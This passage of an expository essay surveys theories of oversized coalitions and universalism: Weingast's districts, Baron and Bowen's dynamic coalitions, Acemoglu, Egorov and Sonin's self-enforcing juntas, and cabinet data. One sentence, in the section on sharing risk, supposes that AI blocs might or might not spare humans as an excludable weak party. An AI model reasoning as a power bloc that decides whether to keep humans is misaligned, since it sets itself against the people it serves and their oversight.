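| Three districts | 3.6 | 6.4 | −3.6 | 2.4 |
| All five districts | 6 | 4 | nobody is outside | 4 |

If every majority of three is equally likely, a district has a 60 percent chance of belonging to the one that forms. Its expected gain is 0.6 × 6.4 − 0.4 × 3.6 = 2.4, compared with a certain gain of 4 under universalism. *Weingast, B. (1979), A Rational Choice Perspective on Congressional Norms* (2016), a set of reading notes on the article, gives the general result. With an odd number of districts N, a district's chance of belonging to a bare majority is a = (N + 1)/2N. If each project brings a benefit b at a cost c, the district expects a(b − c) from majority rule and b − c from universalism. Since a is less than 1, universalism is better whenever projects are worth more than they cost.

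The advantage comes entirely from building more good projects. Three projects produce a total net gain of 12, and five produce 20. If the legislators were dividing a fixed sum of 100 instead, each would average 20 under either arrangement, because a 60 percent chance of 33.3 has the same average as a certain 20. They would then prefer universalism only if they disliked risk.

That dislike of risk could still be strong. Economists often model it by assuming that the value a person places on money rises with its square root, so each extra unit is worth less than the one before. A legislator with those preferences would take any guaranteed payment above 12 over the gamble. The legislature could therefore waste almost 40 percent of the money, and its members would still prefer equal shares of the rest to a random majority. Under Riker's assumptions, which leave out this dislike, universalism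 has no advantage.

Weingast's result also changes if projects cost more than they are worth. If each project costs 12 and brings its district a benefit of 10, each district loses 2 under universalism but an average of 1.2 under a random majority. Yet no legislator wants to withdraw a project alone, because the district would give up 10 and save only 2.4 in tax. In a 1981 article, Shepsle and Weingast extended the theory to some wasteful projects by counting benefits as a politician might. If 4 of the 12 goes to workers and contractors in the district, its legislator may count that spending as a further gain. The project is then politically worth 14, and universalism is again better than a random majority, with a net political gain of 2 per district instead of an average of 1.2.

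#### Who might be outside the majority

All these averages rest on the assumption that every district is equally likely to be excluded. *The geographic scope of domestic spending* (1995), a chapter that tests the theory, identifies uncertainty about inclusion as the main cause of universalism in Weingast's and Shepsle's work. Legislators who can predict which side they will be on may no longer want universalism.

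If projects again cost 6 and a district's chance of belonging to the majority is p, its average gain from majority rule is 10p − 3.6. This is more than the 4 it gains under universalism if p is above 0.76. Suppose three districts each have an 80 percent chance of inclusion and the other two each have a 30 percent chance. The three expect to gain 4.4 each under majority rule, so they prefer it to universalism. The other two expect to lose 0.6 each, but they don't have the votes to change the rule.

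The history of Congress fits this condition fairly well. Until the 1870s, local spending rarely benefited more than half of districts directly, and until the end of Reconstruction, support for it followed party lines. A legislator whose party had a secure majority had little reason to fear exclusion. Universal coalitions became common later, as recurrent spending grew and the Democratic Party came to dominate the South.

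Even equally uncertain legislators have trouble keeping the agreement. Once three of them know they form a majority, they can gain 6.4 each by dropping the other two, instead of the 4 they get under universalism. Weingast found that bare majorities make up the core of the ordinary majority game, meaning that no group with enough votes to change the outcome can make all its members better off by doing so. Bare majorities are more stable here than in Riker's game because Weingast ruled out side payments, so an outsider cannot bid for a winner's vote. To get universalism, he let the legislators choose a different game in which only the coalition of everyone could act. He interpreted the custom in Congress as that choice of rules, though a custom binds a majority only if its members would lose something by breaking it.

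A coalition that includes everyone can still treat its members very unequally. *Universalism and the Value of Political Power* models such a coalition, whose members bargain over their shares knowing what each would get if cooperation broke down. In a simple case, three strong members would each get 25 after a breakdown and two weak ones would each get 5. If they have 100 to divide and split the gains from cooperation equally, each strong member gets 28 and each weak one gets 8. The paper applies its model to a bridge-building budget from 1992 and estimates that about 17 percent of the money would have gone elsewhere if it had been allocated by need alone.

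### An agreement that comes up for a vote every year

Many laws and spending programmes stay in force until a legislature changes them. Baron and Bowen (2013), in *Dynamic Coalitions*, showed how this persistence could keep a coalition together without a rule requiring it. In their model, a randomly chosen legislator proposes each year how to divide a dollar. The legislature votes between that proposal and last year's division, and the winner takes effect and becomes the status quo for the following year.

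Three legislators, A, B and C, divide a dollar each year by majority vote. A and B currently get 50 cents each, and C gets nothing. C could try to break up their coalition by offering A the whole dollar this year. C would still get nothing this year, but A's and C's votes would end the coalition between A and B. The next year, whoever was selected to propose would pick a partner at random and form a new coalition. Each legislator would then expect an average of about 33 cents a year.

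Whether A accepts C's offer depends on the discount factor δ, the value of a dollar next year as a fraction of a dollar today. Keeping the coalition is worth 1/(2(1 − δ)) to A, and the offer is worth 1 + δ/(3(1 − δ)), so A does better by keeping the coalition if δ is above 3/4. With δ at 0.9, the coalition is worth 5 dollars and the offer is worth 4. If A is less patient, with δ at 0.5, the coalition is worth only 1 dollar and the offer is worth 1.33, so A accepts.

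The same reasoning can protect a surplus partner. In a legislature of five, three votes are enough, but four legislators may split each year's dollar equally, at 25 cents each. Three of them could expel the fourth and take 33 cents each. If the other legislators treated this as the end of the coalition, the three would get 33 cents for one year and then expect only 20 cents a year once coalition-building started again. With δ at 0.95, staying together is worth $5 to each of them, and expelling the fourth is worth $4.13. By Baron and Bowen's general formula, δ above about 0.94 guarantees that such a four-member coalition can last.

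But legislators start again at random after an expulsion only because each expects the others to; the rules do not require it. If they instead expected three-member coalitions from the start, three legislators could share the dollar and permanently exclude the other two. This is guaranteed to be an equilibrium when δ is above about 0.83. So the model can explain why an existing surplus coalition lasts, but not why legislators would choose it over a smaller one.

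The result also depends on how legislators vote when two options are equally good for them. C could offer B 50 cents to form a new coalition without A, and B would be no better or worse off. Baron and Bowen assume that B votes for the status quo in such cases. If legislators instead support the proposal, another equilibrium is a "rotating dictatorship" in which each year's proposer has all the bargaining power. Laboratory games with three players do not support that prediction.

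#### Members who would welcome a collapse

A legislator may receive money from a coalition without wanting it to survive. Baron and Bowen count a legislator as a member of a dynamic coalition only if he or she strictly prefers that it continue. The next table shows two ways for a majority of three among five legislators to divide a dollar. If the coalition collapsed, each of the five legislators would again expect 20 cents a year.

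| Three senior members | Fourth legislator | Fifth legislator | Who wants the coalition to last |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 cents each | 22 cents | 6 cents | The senior members and the fourth |
| 25 cents each | 15 cents | 10 cents | The senior members only |

In the first row, the fourth legislator is a junior partner who gets less than the others but would still lose something if the coalition fell. In the second row, the fourth and fifth legislators would both vote to bring the coalition down if they got the chance. Counting everyone who gets a benefit would make both coalitions look universal, but only four legislators would defend the first and only three the second.

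Equal shares for everyone are harder to sustain. If all five legislators get 20 cents, and the next coalition would also give them an average of 20 cents, none of them fears a collapse. In Baron and Bowen's model, equal shares can last only if legislators might waste money after a collapse. For instance, the next proposer might give 20 cents each to three legislators, including the proposer, and waste the other 40. The proposer would also get 20 cents from equal shares for all, so the model allows a random choice between the two. Each legislator would then expect only about 13 cents after a collapse and would have a reason to defend the universal agreement.

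That threat isn't very credible. The paper acknowledges that it disappears if proposers choose the least wasteful option when several are equally good for them. Fear of exclusion more naturally supports a coalition that leaves somebody out, because its members can see what they would lose.

### Ruling groups without binding promises

A legislator who loses in Baron and Bowen's model keeps a vote and may be back in the coalition next year, but losing a power struggle inside a military junta can be permanent. In *Coalition Formation in Political Games*, Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin (2006) modelled groups in which nobody can enforce a promise not to expel a partner later. This working paper was the basis for an article they published in 2008.

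Each player has a fixed amount of power, such as guns or loyal followers, and everyone knows how much the others have. A subgroup can expel the rest of the ruling group if it has more than a set share α (at least one half) of the group's total power. Expelled players lose all their power and never return. The survivors may then expel someone else under the same rule. In the version used here, the final survivors divide the prize in proportion to their power, so each wants to survive in a group with as little total power as possible.

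Before helping with an expulsion, players therefore ask whether they would be next. The model answers this by working upwards from the smallest groups:

1. A single player is self-enforcing, because nobody else remains who could expel it.
2. A pair is self-enforcing if neither player has more than α of their combined power.
3. A larger group is self-enforcing unless it contains a smaller self-enforcing group with more than α of its power.

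The definition is recursive, because checking whether a group is self-enforcing requires knowing which of its subgroups are. If the original group is not self-enforcing, a smaller group that is self-enforcing and strong enough will take over. If several qualify, the one with the least total power wins, because each of its members gets a larger share than in any of the others.

#### Powers of 3, 4 and 5

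Suppose a weak player has 3 units of power, a middle player has 4 and a strong player has 5, and a subgroup needs more than half of the total power to expel the rest. Even the strong player has only 5 of the 12 units, so nobody can win alone, but any two can expel the third. The table gives the shares they would get if the expulsions stopped there.

| Ruling group | Weak player | Middle player | Strong player | What would happen next |
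|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 25% | 33% | 42% | No expulsion |
| Middle and strong | 0% | 44% | 56% | The strong player expels the middle one |
| Weak and strong | 37.5% | 0% | 62.5% | The strong player expels the weak one |
| Weak and middle | 43% | 57% | 0% | The middle player expels the weak one |

The middle player would want to help expel the weak one if its own share then stayed at 44 percent. But the strong player would hold 5 of the remaining 9 units and could take everything, so the middle player refuses. The weak player refuses to join either of the others against the third because its partner could likewise take everything. All three stay, although each is a surplus partner on a simple count of power.

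The weak player is safe because the other two cannot trust each other. If the strong player could make a binding promise to keep the middle one, the two would expel the weak player and both would gain. Better enforcement of agreements helps a legislature keep a universalist bargain, but here it would lead to the weak player's expulsion.

Under simple majority rule, a pair can be self-enforcing only if its members have exactly equal power. Three players can hold one another in check as long as the strongest has no more power than the other two combined. Acemoglu and colleagues therefore expect three-person juntas to be more common than two-person ones.

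#### When the weak player loses its protection

If the other players stay at 4 and 5 units of power, the weak player is still safe with 2 units, because the strong player has only 5 of the 11 units. It is also safe with exactly 1 unit, because the strong player then has half the total and needs a majority. If the weak player has less than 1 unit, the strong player has a majority alone and expels both of the others.

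The weak player therefore needs at least as much power as the gap between the other two. Having 3 units instead of 1 gives it a larger share of the prize but doesn't make it safer. The weak player needs less power when the gap is smaller, but it loses its protection if the gap disappears. Two players with 5 units each are safe from each other because neither has more than half of their combined power, so they can expel a player with 3 units and split the prize.

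Changing the share of power needed for an expulsion gives stranger results. The players in the next table again have 3, 4 and 5 units.

| Share a subgroup must exceed | Who stays | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| From 50% to just under 55.6% | All three | No pair is self-enforcing |
| From 55.6% to just under 57.1% | Middle and strong | They are now safe from each other |
| From 57.1% to just under 58.3% | Weak and middle | They are also safe, and have less total power |
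| From 58.3% to just under 62.5% | Middle and strong | The weak and middle players can no longer expel the strong one |
| From 62.5% to just under 66.7% | Weak and strong | They are safe, and have less total power than the middle and strong players |
| From 66.7% to just under 75% | Middle and strong | No other pair can expel anyone |
| 75% or more | All three | No pair has enough power to expel anyone |

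At first, a stricter requirement for expulsion protects only the two stronger players, by making them safe from each other. They no longer need the weak player and can still expel it. In two of the intermediate threshold ranges, the weak player survives only because a stronger player prefers a partner that will take a smaller share. It becomes secure again when the threshold reaches 75 percent, because the other two together have only 9 of the 12 units.

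The vulnerable range is much wider for a player with 1 unit of power, which the other two can expel at every threshold from 55.6 percent to just under 90 percent. In general, if the stronger players have powers a and b, with b the larger, they are safe from each other when b/(a + b) is no more than α. They can expel a weak player with power w when (a + b)/(a + b + w) is greater than α. If both conditions hold, the weak player is secure only if one of the stronger players would rather keep it and expel the other.

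A serious problem with the simple-majority version is that it treats a majority of 50.1 percent as certain to win, when in a real struggle a small advantage may be too risky to use. If the strong player needs 60 percent of their combined power to risk attacking its partner, any partner more than two-thirds as strong is safe from it. Two closely matched players could then form a stable pair and drop a much weaker third. The protection in the original example depends on the strong player being able to exploit an advantage of 5 to 4.

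#### More than two strong players

With four or more players, the strongest may be expelled. If a player with 10 units joins the original three and the threshold stays at half, the newcomer has 10 of the 22 units. It cannot win alone, but it would have a majority in any smaller group it joined. The other three have 12 units and already form a self-enforcing group, so they expel the newcomer. This is one of the cases in which Acemoglu and colleagues find that the most powerful individual does not belong to the ruling group.

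Three closely matched players with 10, 11 and 12 units are safe together without anyone else. If a fourth player has only half a unit, they expel it because nobody needs it, as it is too weak to help the player with 10 units against the one with 11.

A fourth player with 3 units, by contrast, survives. It forms a self-enforcing group with the players who have 10 and 11, and this group holds 24 of the 36 units and expels the player with 12. Both strong players prefer the weak partner because its share of the prize is based on 3 units instead of 12. So a weak player can benefit from claiming only a small share, but it must still have enough power to stop one of its partners from taking over.

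These calculations leave out anyone who could attack the ruling group from outside. Egorov and Sonin (2026), in *The Political Economics of Non-democracy*, survey threats that include mass protests and revolutions as well as palace coups. A weak partner's followers might be worth keeping for defense against an outside enemy, even if they made no difference to the balance of power inside the group. A purge might also leave the group too weak to defend itself.

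### Sharing a risk or needing a counterweight

Weak players get protection for different reasons under universalism and in the 3-4-5 example. A legislator supports universalism because they expect to be excluded themselves one day. In the 3-4-5 example, the middle player needs the weak player's 3 units to stop the strong player from taking over, whether or not it imagines itself in the weak player's position.

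The difference matters when everyone can tell in advance who the permanent loser will be, because fear of exclusion then gives the others a good reason to insure one another but no reason to insure the loser. In the example of five districts with projects worth 10 and costing 6, suppose the other four always exclude district E. If a random three of those four formed each majority, each of the four would have a 75 percent chance of inclusion and an average gain of 3.9. Giving all five districts a project would raise that gain to 4, but sharing only among the four would raise it to 5.2 and leave E with a loss of 4.8.

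Repeated bargaining can protect a surplus partner, E, only if the other four members treat its expulsion as a threat to themselves. In Baron and Bowen's model, legislators expect any expulsion to dissolve the coalition, and this fear protects even a surplus partner. But the four might agree that E is a special case and that dropping it breaks no promise among themselves. Someone who predicts that AI blocs would spare humans to avoid a dangerous precedent has to explain why the blocs would not make the same exception for humans.

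The middle player would keep a weak partner as a counterweight even if that partner were of an entirely different kind, provided that the partner's power counted in the struggle and it would still be there when the strong player attacked. Because this protection does not depend on anyone seeing a resemblance, it is more robust to differences between the players, but it lasts only while the weak player has enough power.

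Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin's model holds each player's power fixed. If the weak player's power were slowly shrinking, the middle player would have reason to act before it fell below 1 unit, because the strong player could then overpower both of them together. To prevent this, the middle player might give the weak player weapons or money. But it would need the weak player to keep only that 1 unit, so it would have no reason to restore the other two units.

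## What the data on cabinets show

Cabinets offer the best data for testing these models because researchers can look up which parties held ministries, how many seats each had and how many a majority required. Oversized cabinets are common, although they cluster in a few countries. The reasons for including the extra parties are much harder to establish.

### How often oversized cabinets form

Published estimates of the share of cabinets that are oversized range from about 18 to 38 percent. Kaare Strøm and Benjamin Nyblade reported that about 22 percent of multiparty cabinets in 17 European countries between 1945 and 1999 had at least one party more than they needed. Crombez found a smaller share in eleven parliamentary democracies, while Improta, whose count runs to 2021, found a larger one. Klenke (2015), in *Bicameral Oversized Coalitions*, cites a still higher figure from James Druckman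 and Michael Thies, who looked only at countries with two-chamber parliaments. Argelina Figueiredo and her co-authors classified more than 35 percent of Latin American governments as supermajoritarian.

| Count | Countries and period | What the total includes | Oversized |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crombez | 11 democracies, 1945–1992 | Governments formed when no party had a majority | 17.9% |
| Strøm and Nyblade | 17 European countries, 1945–1999 | Cabinets with more than one party | about 22% |
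| Improta | 20 West European countries, 1945–2021 | All cabinets | 31% |
| Figueiredo and co-authors | Latin America, 1979–2011 | Governments | over 35% |
| Druckman and Thies | 10 West European countries with two chambers | All governments, counting as oversized only those with a surplus in both chambers | 38% |

Some of the disagreement comes from the totals. Suppose a country has had 100 cabinets. Fifteen were single-party majorities, 15 were single-party minorities, 15 were minority coalitions, 33 were minimal winning coalitions and 22 were oversized. If no party had a majority when the oversized cabinets formed, the same 22 cabinets can give four different percentages:

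| Cabinets included in the total | Number | Oversized share |
|---|---|---|
| All cabinets | 100 | 22% |
| Those formed when no party had a majority | 85 | 26% |
| Those with more than one party | 70 | 31% |
| Majority coalitions only | 55 | 40% |

Including single-party cabinets in the total should lower Improta's percentage, so it cannot explain why that percentage is higher than Strøm and Nyblade's. Improta covers more countries and another two decades, which may explain some of the difference. Counting parties instead of seats may also inflate Improta's figure.

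Researchers also disagree about which governments belong in the data. Crombez left out parliaments in which one party had a majority, reasoning that such parties almost always govern alone. When a majority party does share office, it needs none of its partners, so these coalitions are the purest examples of the puzzle. In some Latin American countries, oversized coalitions form only when one party already has a majority.

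Counting cabinets also gives short-lived ones as much weight as long-lived ones. If a country has four oversized cabinets that last a year each and then a minimal winning cabinet that lasts four years, 80 percent of its cabinets are oversized, but they govern for only half the time. Italy, where governments fell often, supplies a fifth of Crombez's cases, even though he dropped five Italian governments that failed their first vote in parliament.

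The averages also depend heavily on which countries a researcher includes, because oversized coalitions are common in some democracies and rare or absent in others. Italy and the Netherlands account for 27 of the 33 surplus majorities in Crombez's data. Belgium had five and Germany one, while the other seven countries formed 90 governments without any. Excluding Italy and the Netherlands lowers the share of surplus majorities from 18 percent to under 5 percent. In Latin America, only six of the 18 presidential countries had any oversized coalitions between 1979 and 2012. Tuttnauer, in *Supersize me*, calls oversized cabinets the norm in Finland, Switzerland and Israel, none of which Crombez included.

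### Whether minimal winning cabinets form more often than chance predicts

In several of these counts, oversized cabinets are about as numerous as minimal winning ones. Most parliaments allow many more oversized coalitions than minimal winning ones, so these similar numbers are weaker evidence against Riker than they seem. A fair test has to compare the cabinets that formed with all those that could have formed.

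A parliament with p parties has 2^p − 1 possible governments, from each party alone to all of them together. The five-party parliament used earlier, with 5, 40, 26, 25 and 4 seats, has 31. Only three are minimal winning, while 13 are oversized and 15 lack a majority. If all 31 were equally likely, a minimal winning coalition would form about one time in ten.

*The Conditional Impact of Incumbency on Government Formation* (Martin and Stevenson, 2009) makes this comparison for 256 government formations in Europe, mostly between the 1940s and the 1990s. The parties had 65,320 possible governments to choose from. Its statistical model, a conditional logit, gives every possible government a score based on its features. A government's chance of forming depends on how its score compares with those of the alternatives available at the time.

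They found that a minimal winning coalition was three times as likely to form as an oversized or minority one, other things being equal. In a 2001 article, they had estimated that it was about twice as likely to form as an oversized one. The last column of the next table applies the newer estimate to the five-party parliament.

| Type of government | Possible governments | Share if all are equally likely | Share if each minimal winning coalition is three times as likely |
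|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal winning | 3 | 10% | 24% |
| Oversized | 13 | 42% | 35% |
| Minority | 15 | 48% | 41% |

Each minimal winning coalition has a threefold advantage, but oversized coalitions still form more often as a group because more of them are possible. Riker therefore identified a real tendency, which the raw counts understate, but it falls far short of his claim that only minimum winning coalitions occur.

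The estimate holds other features of a coalition constant, including its number of parties and its ideological divisions. An extra party usually adds to both, so the total disadvantage of being oversized may be larger than three to one. On the other hand, Martin and Stevenson left out cabinets that ended because they voluntarily took in another party. That made sense for a study of why governments return to office, but some of the omitted enlargements may have created oversized cabinets.

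#### Partners left over from the last government

Some surplus partners may stay in cabinet out of habit. Suppose three parties govern together because they need all their seats, and an election then gives two of them a majority without the third. If they all keep governing together, the third party is now surplus, even though the others never invited it as an extra partner.

On Martin and Stevenson's estimates, an outgoing government is about two and a half times as likely to form again as an otherwise similar alternative is to form. This nearly cancels the threefold disadvantage of being oversized. But new governments very similar to the outgoing one were only 17 percent more likely to form than dissimilar ones, and the difference could easily have been due to chance. If the other two parties drop the third, they might therefore lose most of the outgoing government's advantage.

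An outgoing government's advantage depends on how it ended. After a public quarrel between its members, it was about a quarter as likely to form as an alternative. If it had not broken up in conflict and the rules let it stay on after an election without resigning, it was almost nine times as likely. Only Denmark, Norway and Sweden had such rules, and none of them had a surplus majority in Crombez's data. Inertia is therefore a plausible reason for keeping a surplus partner, but there is no sign that it is a common one in the countries where governments can most easily continue.

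### Rival explanations in parliamentary systems

Volden and Carrubba tested five explanations for oversized coalitions together, using data from 24 countries between 1955 and 1998. The explanations overlap, so researchers who test only one may credit it with the effects of another. In a parliament with many small parties, for example, the leading party may be weak and fear blackmail, and the parties may also find it hard to keep a vote trade going.

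The vote-trading explanation, that coalitions add partners where bargains are harder to maintain, did best in the comparison, but two earlier explanations are similar. Riker expected leaders to add extra partners when they were unsure of their numbers, and Luebbert expected them to do so when one partner could blackmail them. All three explanations predict larger cabinets where leaders cannot rely on their partners, so the finding supports that general idea more strongly than it supports vote trading in particular.

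#### Crombez's test

Crombez's model predicts surplus majorities where the largest party is small and far from the centre. He tested this with ordered probit, a technique that treats minority governments, minimal winning coalitions and surplus majorities as steps on a single scale. He took parties' policy positions from a project that had coded their election manifestos, and measured how far the largest party stood from the average position.

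Both variables had the predicted effect, and neither effect was likely to be due to chance. The coefficient on the largest party's seat share was −5.43, where a share of 40 percent counts as 0.4. For a government with an 18 percent chance of being a surplus majority, the average in the sample, that chance would rise to about 35 percent if its largest party's seat share were ten percentage points lower and nothing else changed, and fall to about 7 percent if the share were ten points higher.

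Crombez seems too generous in calling this strong and consistent support for his theory. With only these two variables, his equation put 47 percent of governments in the right category. Guessing "minority government" every time would have been right for 42 percent, just ten fewer governments out of 184. The equation's success rate rose to 55 percent when Crombez added measures of how divided the parliament was.

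Another weakness is that Italy and the Netherlands together supply most of the surplus majorities, so something else about these two countries may have produced the result. Crombez estimated the model eleven more times, each time allowing one country to have its own baseline, and reached the same conclusions. But adjusting for one of the two still leaves the other in the data, so his check does not rule this out.

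### Presidents and their coalitions

Presidents do not need a majority in the legislature to stay in office, so the threat of a no-confidence vote, which is central to Crombez's model, largely disappears. But they still need votes to pass laws, and they often give ministries to other parties in return for those votes.

The Latin American data cover 168 cabinets from 1979 to 2012, in all 18 countries with presidential systems, and are based on seats in the lower house. Each country contributes one observation a year, for a total of 439.

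Presidents with extensive legislative powers, such as strong vetoes or the right to issue decrees, were the most likely to have oversized cabinets. With other conditions held equal, the most powerful presidents in the sample were 32 percentage points more likely to have one than the least powerful. This may seem surprising, since a president who can rule by decree has less need of allies. These powers may help a president keep a large coalition in order. Parties may also be more eager to join a government that controls most decisions, so the president can bring in extra partners with fewer concessions. The regression does not distinguish between these explanations.

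Oversized cabinets were also more likely when inflation was low, when parliament was more fragmented, and early in a president's term. Each additional "effective" party raised the chance of an oversized cabinet by a factor of about 1.2. The effective number of parties gives large parties more weight than small ones, so the five-party parliament above has only 3.4 effective parties.

These results contradict Crombez's on several points:

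| Condition | Crombez's parliamentary governments | Latin American presidential governments |
|---|---|---|
| The leading party has fewer seats | Oversized cabinets more likely | Less likely |
| The leading party is further from the centre | More likely | Less likely |
| The parliament is more fragmented | Less likely | More likely |

The disagreement over fragmentation more plausibly reflects differences in institutions than in measurement, because Crombez's index and the effective number of parties express the same quantity in different forms. In a fragmented European parliament, a minority government can survive if its opponents cannot agree on a replacement. A president does not depend on divided opponents to stay in office, but still has to find votes for each bill. Whatever the reason, the evidence does not support a general rule that weak leaders build oversized coalitions.

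Part of the fragmentation effect may also be arithmetic. If three parties have equal numbers of seats, one in four winning coalitions is oversized. With nine equal parties, 130 of 256 are. Presidents who picked winning coalitions at random would therefore have more oversized cabinets in fragmented legislatures, even if they did not fear desertion. Martin and Stevenson's method accounts for this because it compares each government with every alternative, unlike a regression that records only whether a country had an oversized cabinet in a given year.

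#### Month by month in Brazil

A separate analysis covered Brazil's cabinets over the 264 months from 1989 to 2010. Studying one country avoids many differences in history and law that could distort comparisons between countries, and Brazil has data on how individual legislators voted.

If presidents recruit extra parties because their supporters are unreliable, oversized cabinets should be more common when party discipline is low. The analysis found no clear relationship between discipline and oversized cabinets. It measured discipline as the gap between the share of a party's members who voted as the government leader recommended and the share who voted against the recommendation.

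This is a problem for the explanation based on unreliable supporters. An oversized coalition also gives its members more freedom to rebel, because the government doesn't need all their votes. So low discipline and oversized cabinets should go together whether indiscipline leads presidents to recruit more partners or the extra partners make indiscipline safer. The explanation could still hold if presidents worry less about individual rebels than about whole parties leaving, which a measure of discipline inside parties would miss.

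Presidential popularity made no clear difference either. The comparison across countries used inflation as a proxy for popularity because opinion polls were not available everywhere. The Brazilian polls suggest that the effect of inflation may have had little to do with the president's popularity.

### Partners needed for a second chamber or a special majority

The counts above nearly always use lower-house seats, so some partners classed as surplus may have been needed to meet another quota.

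#### Do governments seek control of the upper house?

Druckman, Martin and Thies (2005), in *Influence Without Confidence*, argued that upper houses affect which governments form even where they cannot vote one out. According to Klenke, they examined 15,590 possible coalitions in eight West European countries and found that those with majorities in both chambers were about three times as likely to form. An upper house that can only delay laws may still make a government look weak, so party leaders have a reason to want its support.

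The finding has not held up well. Sebastian Eppner and Steffen Ganghof re-ran the analysis in 2015 and reproduced the numbers, but found that two countries with weak upper houses accounted for the entire result. Druckman and colleagues had also miscoded one of the two, Ireland. The reliance on weak upper houses undermines the argument as well as the estimate, since leaders should care most about upper houses that can block their laws.

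Volden and Carrubba found no support for the idea that governments become oversized to win upper-house majorities. Their finding would be compatible with Druckman and colleagues' result even if that result were sound, because leaders may prefer coalitions that control the upper house without making them oversized. For example, two parties that together hold 51 percent of the seats in each chamber control both without a surplus partner in either.

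Later work by the same critics suggests that the type of upper house matters. Ganghof and Eppner (2016) studied 21 democracies from 1955 to 2015 and ranked veto institutions, such as upper houses that can block any law, by how restrictive they were. Possible coalitions were more likely to form if they controlled the restrictive institutions, but controlling permissive ones made no such difference. This result fits the theory better than an effect found only in weak chambers.

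Ganghof and Eppner also found that countries were more likely to weaken or abolish restrictive veto institutions, unless the institution's party make-up consistently matched the government's support. Some of the most troublesome upper houses may therefore have disappeared during the period, and those that survived may be the ones governments could already control easily. This makes it harder to tell how many extra partners governments have taken in because of upper houses.

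In Brazil, cabinets were more often oversized in the lower house when the government's seat share differed more between the two chambers. Moving from the smallest gap to the largest raised the chance of an oversized cabinet by about 27 percentage points. The analysis used the absolute size of the gap, so a government with 60 percent of the lower house and 45 percent of the Senate scores the same as one with those numbers reversed. The gap can also grow because the government has many seats in the lower house, which is what makes it oversized. The result therefore doesn't establish that presidents added partners to win the Senate. Across Latin America, countries with two chambers were no more likely to have oversized cabinets than countries with one.

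#### Special majorities

A minority that can block certain laws poses a similar problem. If a law needs two-thirds of the votes, for example, any group with more than a third can stop it. Eppner and Ganghof (2017), in *Institutional veto players and cabinet formation*, therefore group minority vetoes with second chambers that have the same powers as the first.

In the comparison of Latin American countries, the size of the majority needed to amend the constitution had no consistent effect on whether cabinets were oversized. But a demanding rule affects a president only if the president wants to change the constitution, so the Brazilian analysis counted how many votes each month required a special majority. Oversized cabinets were more likely when there were more of these votes, with a difference of about 10 percentage points between the lowest and highest monthly totals.

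That result is fragile, because it lost statistical significance when the analysis accounted for whether the cabinet had already been oversized one or two months earlier. Cause and effect could also run the other way, because a president who already has a large coalition may use it to propose constitutional changes. Some versions of the analysis looked at votes from a few months before, but that does not rule this out, since a cabinet usually stays much the same for longer than that.

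#### Partners needed under none of the rules

A different party may be surplus in each chamber, so the figure of 38 percent for governments oversized in both chambers is not decisive evidence that upper houses explain very little. Suppose three parties form a government, and each chamber has 100 seats and requires 51 votes.

| | Lower house | Upper house |
|---|---|---|
| Leading party | 45 | 45 |
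| Partner Q | 4 | 8 |
| Partner R | 8 | 4 |
| Total | 57 | 57 |
| Total without Q | 53 | 49 |
| Total without R | 49 | 53 |

The government is oversized in both chambers, yet it needs Q for its majority in the upper house and R for its majority in the lower house. To establish that a partner is unneeded, researchers have to remove that party from every chamber and check that the government keeps every majority its plans require. They also need to know those plans, because a party whose votes would complete a two-thirds majority is still surplus if the government does not intend to amend the constitution.

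None of the frequency figures above are based on this stricter test, so they all overstate how often leaders take in partners they don't need for any purpose. But leaders probably do take in some such partners. According to Crombez, Michael Laver and Norman Schofield listed special majorities, poor party discipline and the need for national unity after the Second World War as the usual explanations for surplus majorities, but admitted that many cases fit none of them.

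Klenke combines two of these pressures to explain governments that are oversized in both chambers. Drawing on Belgium and Romania, he argues that they form when leaders have major reforms to pass and cannot trust their majorities. If he is right, a partner that is unnecessary on paper, even under the strictest rule, may still protect the government from losing a difficult vote.

### Why regressions reveal little about motive

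A leader can take in a party for several reasons at once. If a prime minister adds a centrist party with seats in both chambers, it might protect against a partner's exit, complete an upper-house majority and pull policy towards the centre. The record shows only that the party joined, so researchers try to infer the motive by looking for conditions under which one reason would apply and the others would not. In real parliaments, however, several reasons often apply at the same time.

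An effect attributed to a measured condition can also come partly from something unmeasured. Martin and Stevenson found this in their own work. In a standard model, an outgoing government appeared nearly seven times as likely to form as an alternative. Once they allowed each party to have its own general tendency to enter government, the figure fell to about two and a half times. Much of the apparent advantage of being in office came from lasting features of the parties, such as their leaders' abilities or their internal divisions.

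A small party might enter one oversized cabinet after another because its leader is good at settling disputes. If the party also usually sits between the others ideologically, regression results could appear to support Axelrod's theory. Controlling for each party's general tendency to govern helps, but doesn't explain that tendency.

A motive may also matter a great deal in some cases even if its average effect is small. Suppose half of a country's oversized cabinets formed to control the senate and the other half to prevent blackmail. Each motive would fully explain one half and none of the other, so a test of either one alone might find only a weak effect. Niikawa and Corcaci's *Re-evaluating the Theoretical Progress of Oversized Coalition Models* addresses this problem with qualitative comparative analysis. This method records which conditions are present in each case and looks for combinations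 that lead to the same result, so it allows for several routes to an oversized cabinet. But it relies on conditions that researchers can observe, and they cannot observe a leader's reasons.

### What the extra partner gains

Most of this research asks why the leading party would want an extra partner. The partner also has to agree to join, and according to Crombez it gets a poor deal, because it cannot bring down the government by leaving. Tuttnauer proposes a benefit that Crombez's model leaves out. A party in an oversized coalition can hold ministries and still occasionally vote against the government, which reduces tension between its ministers and its other members of parliament.

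If an Israeli government holds 68 of the 120 seats in parliament, where 61 make a majority, a partner with 6 seats can oppose an unpopular bill and still leave the government with 62 votes. If the government held only 63 seats, it would be left with 57 votes, so the partner would face much more pressure to support the bill. Even with 68 seats, this freedom is limited, because the government would lose if two partners of this size rebelled together.

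Tuttnauer tests the idea with more than 16,000 votes in the Israeli parliament between 2003 and 2014, under ten coalition governments of various types. If parties rebelled more often in oversized coalitions, that would fit the idea, but it would also fit the older view that leaders recruit extra partners because they expect rebellions. Following the same party from one kind of coalition to another would give better evidence. If a party with the same leaders and policies rebels more often once its votes are no longer essential, the surplus is probably giving it room to do so.

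Tuttnauer's idea also implies that a party valuing its independence may accept fewer ministries than its seat share suggests, in return for the right to dissent. The leading party then gives up fewer ministries but gets a less reliable partner. The more of its spare votes it needs to cover permitted rebellions, the fewer it has left as insurance against a partner leaving.

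## Four governments studied closely

Studying a single government can reveal more about motive than a regression can, because historians and reporters often know what a partner received for joining and what happened when a member left. The table lists one coalition from each of four countries, with its seats in the lower house and a motive that might explain the extra partner.

| Government | Seats | Quota | Surplus partner | Possible motive |
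|---|---|---|---|---|
| Israel, September 2024 | 68 of 120 | 61 | New Hope (4 seats) | Insurance against a partner's exit |
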